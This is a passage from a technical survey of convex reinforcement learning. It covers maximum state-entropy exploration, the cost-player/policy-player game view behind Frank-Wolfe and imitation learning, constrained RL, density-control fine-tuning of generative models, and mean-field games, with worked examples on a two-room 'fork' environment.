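The reward for an unvisited state is now −log σ, which is large but finite. The smoothed function is still concave, its smoothness constant is 2/σ, and it differs from the true entropy by at most σ times the number of states |S|. A smaller σ makes it more accurate but less smooth. Their choice, σ = 0.05ε/|S|, brings the number of states back into the guarantee:

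T ≥ (400|S|/ε²) · log(10 · log|S| / ε)

This is very cautious. For the fork with ε = 0.1, it gives about 564,000 rounds, but the run in the table came within 0.1 nats of the maximum after two rounds.

### From a mixture to one policy

The formula π(a | s) = d(s, a)/d(s) turns a mixture into a single policy with the same occupancy measure. For example, in an equal mixture of the two policies for the tree in the first section, the first policy always continues from state u to A, and the second chooses A or B with equal probability. The first policy reaches u a third of the time and the second reaches it two thirds of the time, so the second should count twice as much in u. The single policy therefore chooses A with probability (1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 2/3. With the matching choice in v, it reaches A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, as the mixture does. Weighting the two policies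 equally in u instead gives a 3/4 chance of A, which led to the uneven coverage seen earlier.

When an environment is too large to tabulate d(s, a), the agent has to store every policy in the mixture. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) avoid both the storage and the repeated density estimates. Their method, EVE, maximises the entropy of the long-run average occupancy over state-action pairs. They prefer the average to the discounted version because a discount of γ makes the agent neglect states much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away.

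EVE starts by adding a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. For a fixed reward, the best policy and its occupancy measure then follow from two eigenvectors u and v of a single matrix, with d(s, a) = u(s, a) · v(s, a). Setting the reward to −log(u · v) makes it match the occupancy it is supposed to discourage. After eliminating v, and with the penalty's weight set to 1, what remains is an update for u alone:

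u(s, a)² ← Σ_{next} P₀(next | s, a) · u(next) / Σ_{prev} [ P₀(s, a | prev) / u(prev) ]

Here "next" and "prev" range over the state-action pairs one step later and one step earlier, and P₀ is the probability of moving between pairs under π₀. The new policy is proportional to π₀(a | s) · u(s, a). It then becomes the reference policy, and the process repeats until the new policy matches the reference policy and the penalty is zero.

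In a small gridworld with a cliff, EVE came close to the upper bound on entropy, log(|S||A|), while the baselines, including the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, reached lower entropy and took more updates. Because the transition probabilities were known in advance, EVE's fewer updates saved computation rather than experience. The theory covers only deterministic environments in which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, so it doesn't apply to the fork.

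### How much experience does it take?

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to build both oracles from experience. Hazan and colleagues do this for small environments, assuming that the agent can restart at any time. Their planner counts transitions and treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In the planner's model, reaching any other state yields the maximum reward at every step from then on. A policy that is optimal in this model either stays among known states, where the model is accurate, or soon reaches an unknown one and collects new data. The counts remain useful when the reward changes, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the reward. The density oracle runs the mixture many times and counts visits to each state.

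For entropy, the number of episodes is, up to logarithmic factors,

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + |S|³/ε⁶.

The second term comes from density estimation. The algorithm needs about |S|/ε² rounds, and in each it must estimate d to within about ε²/|S|, which takes about |S|²/ε⁴ episodes. Halving the permitted error ε therefore multiplies this term by 64.

The EntGame algorithm, from *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023), avoids most of that sampling. It sets the reward for a state-action pair to the negative logarithm of the pair's share of all visits so far. It plans for this reward, with a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions, then runs the resulting policy for one episode and updates the visit counts. The output is an equal mixture of all the policies it has used. One episode per policy is enough because the reward depends only on the average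 over all the policies, so the algorithm doesn't need an accurate estimate of any single policy's occupancy. Every count starts at one instead of zero, which serves as smoothing.

Tiapkin and colleagues study two kinds of entropy in episodes of H steps. One of these, visitation entropy, is the sum over the H steps of the entropy of the agent's state-action distribution at each step. Hazan and colleagues instead average the distributions over time and then take the entropy, which can give a very different answer. In the stay-or-switch world, if an agent starts in A and always switches, its state and action at every step are predictable, so its visitation entropy is zero, even though it divides its time evenly between the two states. Tiapkin and colleagues consider visitation entropy more suitable when the transition probabilities change from step to step.

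Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions, treated as one random outcome. It measures how hard the agent's path is to predict. Because the uncertainty of a sequence is the sum of the uncertainties at each step, given what came before, trajectory entropy has a Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over π of Σ_a π(a | s) · Q(s, a) + entropy of π(· | s)

where Q(s, a) is the entropy of the next state plus the expected value of V there. If transitions are deterministic, the best policy simply chooses every action with equal probability, which doesn't guarantee even coverage, as the fork with three doors showed.

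The table gives the number of episodes each algorithm needs with S states and A actions, up to logarithmic factors. Tiapkin and colleagues converted the first row from the discounted setting.

| Algorithm | Entropy | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | visitation | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| EntGame | visitation | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | visitation | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε |
| RL-Explore-Ent | trajectory | H⁸S⁴A/ε |

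RL-Explore-Ent achieves its 1/ε rate because the Bellman equation includes an entropy term. This term makes the best policy change smoothly with Q, so the loss from acting on a wrong Q is proportional to the square of the error. Knowing Q to within about √ε is therefore enough, and that takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. RegEntGame uses the same idea inside EntGame.

For small enough ε, RegEntGame's bound grows with S, while reward-free exploration, which means collecting enough data to plan well for any later reward, provably needs a number of episodes that grows with S². Spreading visits evenly is therefore an easier problem than preparing for every possible task. But ε must be very small. In the researchers' test environment, with S = 31 and H = 20, RegEntGame's bound is lower than EntGame's only if ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms. At any accuracy a practitioner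 would ask for, EntGame has the better guarantee. These are only upper bounds, and Tiapkin and colleagues had no matching lower bounds, though they conjectured that visitation entropy could also reach a 1/ε rate.

The test environment is a chain of states in which every move has a 10 per cent chance of going the wrong way. Over 100,000 steps, the policy with the highest visitation entropy covered the states most evenly, while the policy with the highest trajectory entropy behaved almost exactly like one that acts at random.

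### The first experiments, and larger state spaces

Hazan and colleagues described their original experiments as a proof of concept. They used three simulated control tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill; Pendulum; and Ant, a four-legged robot. They divided the two-dimensional states of MountainCar and Pendulum into grids of 10 × 9 and 8 × 8 cells, respectively, and counted visits to each cell. For the planner, they used neural networks trained with standard algorithms. They derived the reward from the harsher goal that compares a uniform target with d, but measured success by entropy. They report that entropy rose steadily in all three tasks. As the mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, over 20 runs. They compared their method only with an agent that acted at random.

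Ant also showed the limits of counting. Its state has 29 dimensions, which the researchers reduced to the robot's position and five random combinations of the rest. Even so, the grid they describe has 16² × 15⁵ cells, or about 194 million. They estimated the occupancy from 100,000 steps per round, so at least 99.9 per cent of the cells must have been empty each time.

Recent work mostly replaces counts with distances. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) and *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use a nearest-neighbour estimator. Take N sampled states in q dimensions, and let R_i be the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius R_i contains about k of the N points, so the density near state i is roughly k divided by N times the ball's volume. Averaging the negative logarithm of this density gives

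entropy ≈ (q/N) · Σ_i log R_i + a constant.

The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so an agent can use log(R_i + 1) as its reward for visiting state i. If the stored states come from all earlier policies, this reward is a rough substitute for the gradient of the entropy of those policies' mixture. The reward is high in rarely visited regions and shrinks as the agent visits them more.

Distances between raw camera images mean little, so the estimator usually works on a shorter list of features. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn the features from methods that take them from a fixed, randomly initialised network. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) notes that RE3, a method of the second kind, explores competitively without training an extra model. In both cases, the agent maximises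 the entropy of the features, so anything they leave out doesn't count towards coverage. The guarantees above don't carry over, because they need a density estimate with a known error.

*Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids estimating the density in the special case of diffusion models. A diffusion model generates samples by gradually removing noise, using a learned score, which is the gradient of the log density. The entropy reward is −log density − 1, so its gradient is minus the score. The paper uses this to fine-tune a pretrained model towards less common outputs. It presents its analysis as the first rigorous one for state entropy in a continuous space, but limits that claim to this special case.

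### Several agents at once

Modern simulators can run many copies of an environment at the same time, usually with the same policy in each. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, give each of m agents its own policy and maximise the entropy of their pooled visits. If d_i is the occupancy of agent i and d̄ is the average over all agents, then

entropy of d̄ = average entropy of the d_i + average of KL(d_i ‖ d̄).

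Pooled entropy can therefore be high because each agent explores widely or because the agents differ from one another. With two agents on the fork, one can always go left and the other always right. Each has an entropy of 0.325, and the KL term adds 0.624, which gives the maximum total of 0.949. Two agents that each choose left or right by a coin toss have the same total in expectation, but they end up in the same room half the time, while the first pair always covers both rooms.

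De Paola and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the entropy of a sample falls below the true entropy. The bound implies that low-entropy distributions need fewer samples, which favours specialists. However, the theorem assumes independent samples, and successive states on one trajectory aren't independent. On the fork, for example, every state after the first choice is the same.

Their algorithm uses a policy gradient instead of Frank-Wolfe. In each round, every agent runs one trajectory, the algorithm computes the entropy of the pooled visits, and all agents become more likely to repeat their actions when that entropy was high. The tests used gridworlds with 43 states, either a maze or two rooms joined by a corridor, each with and without random disturbances. Groups of two, four or six agents reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states than a single agent given the same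 number of trajectories.

The researchers then used the collected data for offline learning. They placed a reward of 1 at one goal state, trained a learner on the stored data alone, and repeated this for every possible goal. The learner reached far more of the goals with data from the parallel agents than with data from the single agent or from random actions. But the single agent had only one policy, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain a Frank-Wolfe mixture of policies would have achieved without parallel training.

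### Even coverage is not the same as learning

People usually maximise state entropy because they want an agent to learn about its environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that maximising it can fail to achieve this in an environment shaped like the fork. The agent chooses once between "test" and "random", and then stays for ever in one of two rooms. "Random" leads to either room with equal probability. "Test" always leads to the same room, and the only thing the agent doesn't know about the environment in advance is which one.

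If the agent tests with probability p, the room it reveals gets a share of γ(1 + p)/2 and the other gets γ(1 − p)/2. Entropy is highest when the two shares are equal, so p must be zero. With γ = 0.9 the maximum is again 0.949 nats, and under every policy that attains it, the agent learns nothing about where "test" leads. An agent that always tests would find out at once, but the entropy would be the lowest possible.

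The result concerns an agent that follows the optimal policy once. Viteri and colleagues point out that an algorithm that restarts many times during training, like that of Hazan and colleagues, may well have found where "test" leads before it settles on a policy that never uses it.

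## How does a game with a changing reward solve convex problems?

In the Frank-Wolfe method, a planner finds the best policy for the current reward, and the reward then changes based on the states that policy visits. Zahavy and colleagues treat this as a game between a policy player, which chooses behaviour, and a cost player, which chooses the current reward. Many other algorithms fit the same description, including well-known ones for imitation and constraints, and a single short proof applies to all of them.

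The game is easiest to state for a convex cost f(d) = −F(d), which the agent should minimise. A cost vector λ assigns a cost to every state-action pair, so a policy with occupancy d has total cost λ · d. Minimising this total is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −λ.

### The Fenchel conjugate

The graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangent planes. At each point, the highest of these planes touches the graph, so together the planes determine the function. The Fenchel conjugate of f gives the amount by which a plane with slope λ has to shift to stay below the graph:

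f*(λ) = max over d of [λ · d − f(d)]

It follows directly that λ · d − f*(λ) ≤ f(d) for every λ and d. If f is convex and lower semicontinuous, a mild condition that rules out certain jumps, the best plane at each point closes the gap:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)]

Where f is differentiable, the maximum is at λ = ∇f(d). For example, the conjugate of f(x) = x² is f*(λ) = λ²/4, and λx − λ²/4 is largest at λ = 2x, where it equals x².

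Minimising f over the occupancy polytope therefore means solving

min over d of max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)].

This step needs convexity, because planes can't follow the dents in a nonconvex function, a case that a later section takes up.

The minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and the maximum if the expression is convex in d and concave in λ, and if both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The expression is linear in d, and it is concave in λ because −f* is always concave. The polytope is closed, bounded and convex. The set of allowed cost vectors must contain the gradients of f over the polytope, but these may not form a convex set. For entropy on the fork, they trace a curve, which smoothing keeps bounded, and adding the points in between makes the set convex. The extra cost vectors don't change the maximum, since none of their planes rises above f.

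### The meta-algorithm and its proof

Let L(d, λ) = λ · d − f*(λ) be the amount that the policy player pays the cost player. Zahavy and colleagues adapt a scheme by Abernethy and Wang that repeats two steps for K rounds:

- The cost player chooses a cost vector λ_k, knowing the occupancy measures d_1, …, d_{k−1} of the earlier policies.
- The policy player receives the reward −λ_k and returns a policy with occupancy d_k.

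The algorithm outputs the average occupancy, d̄ = (1/K) · Σ_k d_k. Zahavy and colleagues call it a meta-algorithm because each player can use any suitable method.

A player's average regret is how much better it could have done per round with a single fixed choice, judged in hindsight:

R_λ = max over λ of (1/K) · Σ_k L(d_k, λ) − (1/K) · Σ_k L(d_k, λ_k)

R_π = (1/K) · Σ_k L(d_k, λ_k) − min over d of (1/K) · Σ_k L(d, λ_k)

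R_λ is the cost player's regret and R_π the policy player's. Zahavy and colleagues print the two players' losses the wrong way round, but their theorem needs these definitions. Let d* be an optimal occupancy measure. Then

f(d̄) = max over λ of L(d̄, λ)
= max over λ of (1/K) · Σ_k L(d_k, λ)
= (1/K) · Σ_k L(d_k, λ_k) + R_λ
= min over d of (1/K) · Σ_k L(d, λ_k) + R_π + R_λ
≤ (1/K) · Σ_k L(d*, λ_k) + R_π + R_λ
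≤ f(d*) + R_π + R_λ.

The top line recovers f from its conjugate. L is linear in d apart from a term that doesn't involve d, so the payoff at the average d equals the average payoff over the individual d's. The next two lines substitute the definitions of regret. The two inequalities hold because replacing the best d with d* can only raise the sum, and because no plane rises above f.

The error of the averaged occupancy is therefore at most the sum of the two average regrets, and it goes to zero if they do. The proof doesn't use the minimax theorem, but the theorem guarantees that the swapped problem has the same value, so some cost vector gives an exact lower bound on f(d*). To check progress, a designer can average the cost vectors, plan once more for the resulting reward, and compute the minimum of L(d, λ̄) over d. If this minimum is close to f(d̄), the averaged occupancy is nearly optimal.

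### Why the solution is an average

Suppose the expert on the fork goes left 70 per cent of the time, and f is the squared distance between the agent's state occupancy and the expert's. In each round, the cost player sets the cost to the gradient of f at the average occupancy so far, and the policy player returns the best policy for that cost. If the agent begins by going left, its first ten policies are left, right, left, left, right, left, left, right, left and left. Seven of the ten go left, so the average occupancy matches the expert's exactly.

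The last policy is a poor substitute for the average because it always goes left, which has a cost of 0.146. The final reward doesn't help either, because of the tie at the optimum described earlier. Each policy is a response to a temporary reward, and only the proportions in which the policies occur give the solution.

The agent can achieve the average occupancy by following a mixture of the K policies or by converting that mixture into a single policy, as with Frank-Wolfe.

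### Cost players and the most-visited state

The cost player in this example uses follow the leader, which picks the cost vector that would have done best against all the earlier policies. That vector maximises L(d̄, λ) for the average occupancy d̄ so far, so it is ∇f(d̄). Follow the leader combined with exact planning is Frank-Wolfe with a step size of 1/k. Under suitable assumptions, the average regret of follow the leader is at most a constant divided by √K. If f is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the rate can improve to about 1/K.

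Follow the leader can fail when f has kinks. Take the goal of minimising the occupancy of the most-visited state, f(d) = max_s d(s). Its conjugate is zero when λ is a probability distribution over states and infinite otherwise, so the game is

min over d of max over λ of Σ_s λ(s) · d(s).

The cost player picks a state to penalise, or spreads the penalty over several, and the policy player avoids the penalised states as well as it can. On the fork, the solution is for the cost player to penalise each room half the time and for the policy player to go each way half the time. The most-visited state then has an occupancy of 0.45.

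Suppose the agent can also take a centre door that leads to L, R and three other rooms with equal probability. Always taking it gives every room a share of 0.18, which is the best possible. But follow the leader penalises only one room in each round. The agent can entirely avoid a penalty on L by going right and a penalty on R by going left, so it never takes the centre door, and the largest share in the average occupancy approaches 0.45 instead of 0.18.

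Online mirror descent avoids this by changing the cost vector gradually:

λ_k = argmax over λ of [η · g · λ − B(λ, λ_{k−1})]

Here g is the gradient of the latest payoff with respect to λ, η is a step size, and B is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far λ has moved. Zahavy and colleagues print B with a plus sign, which would reward large moves instead of penalising them. The method is gradient ascent if B is half the squared Euclidean distance, and is called multiplicative weights if B is the KL divergence. In the most-visited-state game, multiplicative weights multiplies each state's penalty by exp(η · d_{k−1}(s)) and then rescales the penalties to sum to one.

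Suppose all six states start with equal penalties. Every policy has the same expected penalty, so the agent might go left. This raises the penalty on L, so the agent goes right in round 2. By round 3, L and R have the highest penalties. The centre door leads to them only two times in five, so it has the lowest expected penalty in this and every later round. After K ≥ 2 rounds, the largest state occupancy, averaged over the rounds, is 0.18 + 0.54/K. In general, the average regret of mirror descent is at most a constant divided by √K, again under some assumptions.

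### Policy players and the cost of experience

The simplest policy player returns a best response, a policy that is optimal for the current reward. Because it sees λ_k before choosing, its regret is never positive. In an unknown environment, a learning algorithm can only find an approximate best response. If the policy in round k is within ε_k of optimal, the policy player's average regret is at most the average of the ε_k.

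Solving each round's problem almost perfectly is wasteful when the reward is about to change, so Zahavy and colleagues also consider algorithms that make one update per round. One of these, UCRL2, keeps a set of transition rules consistent with its data and follows the policy with the highest return under the most favourable rule in that set. This leads it to try actions whose effects are uncertain. In the game the current reward is known, so only the transitions are uncertain. With S states and A actions, UCRL2's average regret is about DS√(A/K), ignoring logarithms, where D is the environment's diameter, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect. The fork has an infinite diameter because R can't be reached from L, so this bound doesn't apply there.

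Another option is mirror-descent policy optimisation (MDPO), which improves the policy for the current reward while penalising departures from the previous policy. It doesn't need a model of the environment and is closer to the algorithms that people use with neural networks. In episodes of H steps, its average regret is at most about H²S√(A/K), a factor of H worse than the corresponding UCRL2 bound. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be adapted to a known, changing reward, but they give these results only for UCRL2 and MDPO.

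The table gives the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The mixing time t measures how quickly the distribution over states stops depending on the starting state.

| Policy player | Cost player's average regret | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| approximate best response | 1/K | t²SA/(ε³δ³) |
| approximate best response | 1/√K | t²SA/(ε⁴δ⁴) |
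| UCRL2 | 1/√K | D²S²A/(ε²δ²) |

Finding a policy within ε_k of optimal takes about 1/ε_k² samples. If ε_k = 1/k, round k takes about k² samples, so K rounds take about K³. An error of ε requires about 1/ε rounds, which gives the 1/ε³ in the top row. If the cost player's regret shrinks only as 1/√K, the game needs about 1/ε² rounds. Setting ε_k = 1/√k is then enough, so round k takes about k samples and K rounds take about K², which is about 1/ε⁴ in total.

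Zahavy and colleagues compare 1/ε³ for approximate best response with 1/ε² for UCRL2, but these figures rest on different assumptions about the cost player. If both use the same 1/√K cost player, the figures are 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε², which favours UCRL2 more.

However, all three bounds assume an oracle cost player that knows each policy's occupancy exactly. A real cost player has to estimate the occupancy, and if it collects fresh data for every policy, the total rises to about 1/ε³ trajectories and UCRL2 loses its advantage. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data to learn the transition probabilities would restore the 1/ε² rate. They also credit Hazan and colleagues with a 1/ε³ bound. That bound holds for an objective with a fixed smoothness constant, but for entropy the bound is the 1/ε⁶ given earlier.

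### Matching an expert

In apprenticeship learning, the agent sees an expert's behaviour but not the reward behind it. If f(d) = ‖d − d_E‖ for some norm, the game becomes

min over d of max over λ of λ · (d − d_E), subject to ‖λ‖_* ≤ 1.

The dual norm ‖·‖_* depends on the norm in f. If that norm is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. The cost player looks for the cost vector on which the agent does worst compared with the expert. If the difference in performance is small even for that vector, the agent does almost as well as the expert under every reward of this size, including the unknown one.

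Several imitation algorithms are versions of this game with different players. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed two of them. Their projection algorithm plans for the reward d_E − d̄, which makes it Frank-Wolfe for half the squared distance. Their max-margin algorithm also recomputes all the mixture weights every round. In the fork example, it would match the expert after two rounds by giving "always left" a weight of 0.7, whereas equal weights took ten rounds. For smooth, strongly convex costs over a polytope, this variant reduces the error by at least a constant factor each round. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this agrees with Abbeel and Ng's experiments, in which max-margin converged faster.

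Syed and Schapire's 2008 algorithm measures the largest difference in any coordinate and uses multiplicative weights as the cost player. A later method replaces its best responses with MDPO updates.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The agent gets a higher reward where the classifier is more likely to mistake it for the expert. This reward follows from the convex objective

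f(d) = ½ · KL(d ‖ m) + ½ · KL(d_E ‖ m), where m = (d + d_E)/2.

Its gradient is ½ · log(d/m). A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of agent and expert examples assigns the agent a probability of d/(d + d_E), which is half of d/m. The gradient is therefore ½ · log of this probability plus a constant, so training the classifier is a way to estimate the follow-the-leader cost. Zahavy and colleagues list GAIL's objective as KL(d ‖ d_E), but their derivation leads to this version with the midpoint m.

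For example, suppose the agent on the fork goes left 90 per cent of the time and the expert 70 per cent. The classifier estimates the probability that a visit came from the agent as 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, in room L and 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, in room R. Room R therefore has the higher reward, so the agent shifts towards it. When the agent's frequencies match the expert's, the classifier outputs one half everywhere and the reward is constant. The theorem about averages doesn't directly cover GAIL as people usually run it, since they train the classifier on the current policy's behaviour and keep the last policy.

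### Convex constraints

A designer may want to minimise f(d) subject to convex constraints g_i(d) ≤ 0. The standard approach adds a penalty μ_i · g_i(d) for each constraint, with multipliers μ_i ≥ 0 that the cost player controls. Writing g_i in terms of its conjugate turns the penalty into μ_i · (v_i · d − g_i*(v_i)). The product of μ_i and v_i means that this isn't jointly concave in the cost player's variables. Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem by substituting ζ_i = μ_i · v_i, which gives

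ζ_i · d − μ_i · g_i*(ζ_i / μ_i).

This expression is concave in ζ_i and μ_i. The policy player needs no changes because it again faces a single cost vector, the sum of all the ζ_i and the cost vector for f. The cost player can still use mirror descent, but follow the leader no longer works in general, because if the average so far violates a constraint, the cost player can raise its payoff without limit by raising μ_i.

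In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) consider only constraints. At each step, the agent observes a vector of measurements, such as distance travelled and whether it hit a rock. They seek a mixture policy whose expected discounted measurements z̄ lie in a convex target set C. If C is a cone, the distance from z̄ to C is the maximum of λ · z̄ over vectors λ of length at most one that satisfy λ · x ≤ 0 for every x in C. This gives a game in which one player chooses λ and the policy player's reward is −λ · z, where z is the current measurement vector. A compact convex set can be converted to a cone by adding one constant coordinate to the measurements.

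Their algorithm, APPROPO, uses online gradient descent for the cost player and approximate best responses for the policy player. After T rounds,

distance ≤ smallest possible distance + (B/(1−γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where B bounds the length of the measurement vector, ε₀ is the planning error and ε₁ is the error in estimating z̄. More rounds reduce the middle term but not the two errors.

If the designer only needs to satisfy the constraints, the planner doesn't have to find an optimal policy. A policy that meets the constraints has a nonnegative return for every λ the cost player may choose, so any policy with a nonnegative return for the current λ will do. If no such policy exists, the constraints can't be satisfied. The algorithm can also store old policies and reuse one whenever it is good enough for the new reward.

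Miryoosefi and colleagues tested APPROPO on a small grid in which a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. They limited the discounted probability of hitting a rock to 0.2 and required a return of at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, APPROPO met the safety limit and achieved a return similar to RCPO's, an earlier method for constrained problems, after about 8,000 steps. It could also keep the rover's visits within a set distance of an even spread over part of the grid, which RCPO can't do. The researchers call the comparison preliminary.

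### Fine-tuning generative models

Recent work applies the same idea to models that generate images and molecules, such as diffusion models and flow models (which move a sample along a learned velocity field). The model is a policy if we treat the unfinished sample as the state and the model's next update to it as the action. The objective depends only on p, the distribution of finished samples.

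Fine-tuning usually maximises the average reward of the samples, minus a penalty α · KL(p ‖ p_pre) for departing from the pretrained model. The optimal p is proportional to p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α) (*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, 2026). But a chemist looking for a new compound may care only about the best few molecules, and the average reward of the best 0.2 per cent is a nonlinear function of the sample distribution p.

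De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Density Control*, optimise such objectives by repeating ordinary fine-tuning. In each round, the reward g is the derivative of the objective at the current model p_{k−1}, and the KL penalty applies to departures from that model. With exact updates, the next model is

p_k(x) ∝ p_{k−1}(x) · exp(g(x)/η).

The penalty weight η keeps each model close to the previous one, so the models don't jump between extremes the way best responses do. De Santi and colleagues can therefore keep only the last model instead of a mixture of all of them.

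Suppose a model produces output A 90 per cent of the time and output B 10 per cent, and the goal is to maximise entropy. The reward is −log p(x), up to a constant. If η = 1, the exponential factor in the update is 1/p(x), which cancels p(x) and makes the outputs equally likely after one round. If η = 2, the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 after one round and to about 1.7:1 after two. *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* proves the one-round result in general for exact updates, but uses several rounds because updates are inexact in practice.

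For a concave objective G and exact updates, De Santi and colleagues prove that

G(p*) − G(p_K) ≤ (L − l)/K · KL(p* ‖ p_pre).

L and l are upper and lower bounds on how sharply G curves compared with entropy. *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) gives a similar 1/K bound for a constrained version. With inexact updates, the models are only guaranteed to converge eventually to a stationary point, and only if the errors shrink fast enough. For entropy, the convergence rate in the earlier paper is about 1/log log k, and log log k is only 2.6 after a million rounds. Entropy also requires each fine-tuned model to supply an accurate score. *A Unified Density Operator View of Flow Control and Merging* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that a common class of fine-tuning methods preserves this information, which earlier analyses had assumed without proof.

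The average reward of the best samples is a concave objective and that of the worst samples is not, although De Santi and colleagues classify them the other way round. Suppose a sample has reward 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The average over the best half is min(1, 2q), which is concave in q, while the average over the worst half is max(0, 2q − 1), which is convex. The 1/K bound therefore doesn't cover the worst-sample objective unless the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model makes the whole objective concave.

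The method can still work outside the conditions of the theorem. In a two-dimensional test, two rounds of Flow Density Control lowered the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of samples from 262.5 to 90.0, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 288.2. In a test with small molecules, the best 0.2 per cent from Flow Density Control had an average reward of 41.8, compared with 39.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its overall average was 27.5, compared with 29.1.

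In *Fenchel Tilting*, Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026) avoid the repeated rounds for concave objectives by first solving the dual problem for the reward. With a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, each reward has only one optimal distribution, so the optimal reward g* determines the solution. They generate samples from the pretrained model, weight each sample x in proportion to exp(g*(x)/α), and retrain the model once on the weighted samples. They handle the worst-case objective separately, by searching over reward thresholds.

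In their own test on the same kind of molecules, this took about an hour, compared with 1.4 days for Flow Density Control. The best 0.2 per cent of molecules had an average reward of 39.4 with their method, 38.4 with Flow Density Control and 38.7 with no fine-tuning. This casts some doubt on the earlier gain, but they ran each competing method only once. On larger, drug-like molecules, Flow Density Control had the highest average reward among the best 10 per cent, at 97.9 against 95.0, though its molecules scored worse on a measure of structural quality. The faster method also depends on its bank of samples. If the pretrained model almost never generates a certain kind of molecule, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples.

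## How is one agent's concave goal a game among many agents?

In the previous section's game, a cost player changes the reward. Geist and colleagues describe a different game for the same concave goals. It has a large crowd of identical agents and no cost player, and the reward in each place depends on how the crowd is distributed.

Mathematicians introduced such mean-field games in 2006 and 2007 to approximate games with many players, which are otherwise hard to solve. The approximation replaces a finite number of players with a continuum, so no individual affects the crowd's distribution. It is then enough to study one representative agent that takes the distribution as given. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) applies these games to crowd motion, traffic and epidemics.

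### The fork as a crowd

A mean-field game has the same ingredients as an MDP, except that the reward R(s, a, d) also depends on the distribution d of the crowd over state-action pairs. An agent with occupancy d′ has return d′ · R(·, d) when the crowd's distribution is d. Four definitions follow:

- A best response to d is a policy that maximises this return while d stays fixed. Finding one is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
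- The exploitability of a policy π is the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else follows π: φ(π) = max over d′ of (d′ − d_π) · R(·, d_π).
- A Nash equilibrium is a policy with zero exploitability.
- A game is monotone if (d − d′) · (R(·, d) − R(·, d′)) ≤ 0 for all d and d′. Roughly, places become less rewarding as the crowd moves into them.

Geist and colleagues turn a utility F into a game by setting the reward to its gradient, R(·, d) = ∇F(d). For state entropy, this is the same reward as in the Frank-Wolfe method, and a state's reward falls as the share of agents in it grows.

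The discounted fork can be pictured as a crowd in which a tenth of the agents leave at every step and newcomers replace them at the start. If 70 per cent of newcomers go left, the reward is −0.54 in room L and 0.31 in room R. An agent that always goes right then does better than the average member of the crowd by 0.534, which is the exploitability. The rooms give the same reward only at p = 1/2, where no agent can gain by deviating.

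At p = 1/2, every individual policy earns the same return, including always going left. This tie is why a fixed reward could not express the goal. But "always left" is not an equilibrium, because if the whole crowd adopted it, the reward in L would fall and the reward in R would rise. The game's only equilibrium is therefore p = 1/2, even though the rewards there don't favor it over any other policy.

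### The two equivalences

The game is monotone exactly when F is concave. Suppose F is concave. Its graph then lies below each of its tangent planes, so for any d and d′,

F(d′) ≤ F(d) + ∇F(d) · (d′ − d) and F(d) ≤ F(d′) + ∇F(d′) · (d − d′).

Adding these inequalities cancels the values of F and leaves (d − d′) · (∇F(d) − ∇F(d′)) ≤ 0, which is monotonicity. Conversely, if monotonicity holds, the slope of F never increases along the straight line from d to d′, so F is concave on every line and therefore concave.

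Geist and colleagues also prove that, for a concave F, the maximisers and the equilibria are the same policies. A policy π is an equilibrium exactly when

∇F(d_π) · (d′ − d_π) ≤ 0 for every d′ in the occupancy polytope,

since this only restates that no deviation pays. If π maximises F, the inequality holds, as the section on fixed rewards showed. Conversely, if the inequality holds, concavity gives F(d′) ≤ F(d_π) + ∇F(d_π) · (d′ − d_π) ≤ F(d_π), so no other policy has a higher utility.

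Only the last step uses concavity. Without it, every maximiser is still an equilibrium, but some equilibria may have low utility. For example, if F(d) = Σ_s d(s)² on the fork, fuller rooms are more attractive. An even split is an equilibrium because both rooms give the same reward, but it has the lowest utility of any split.

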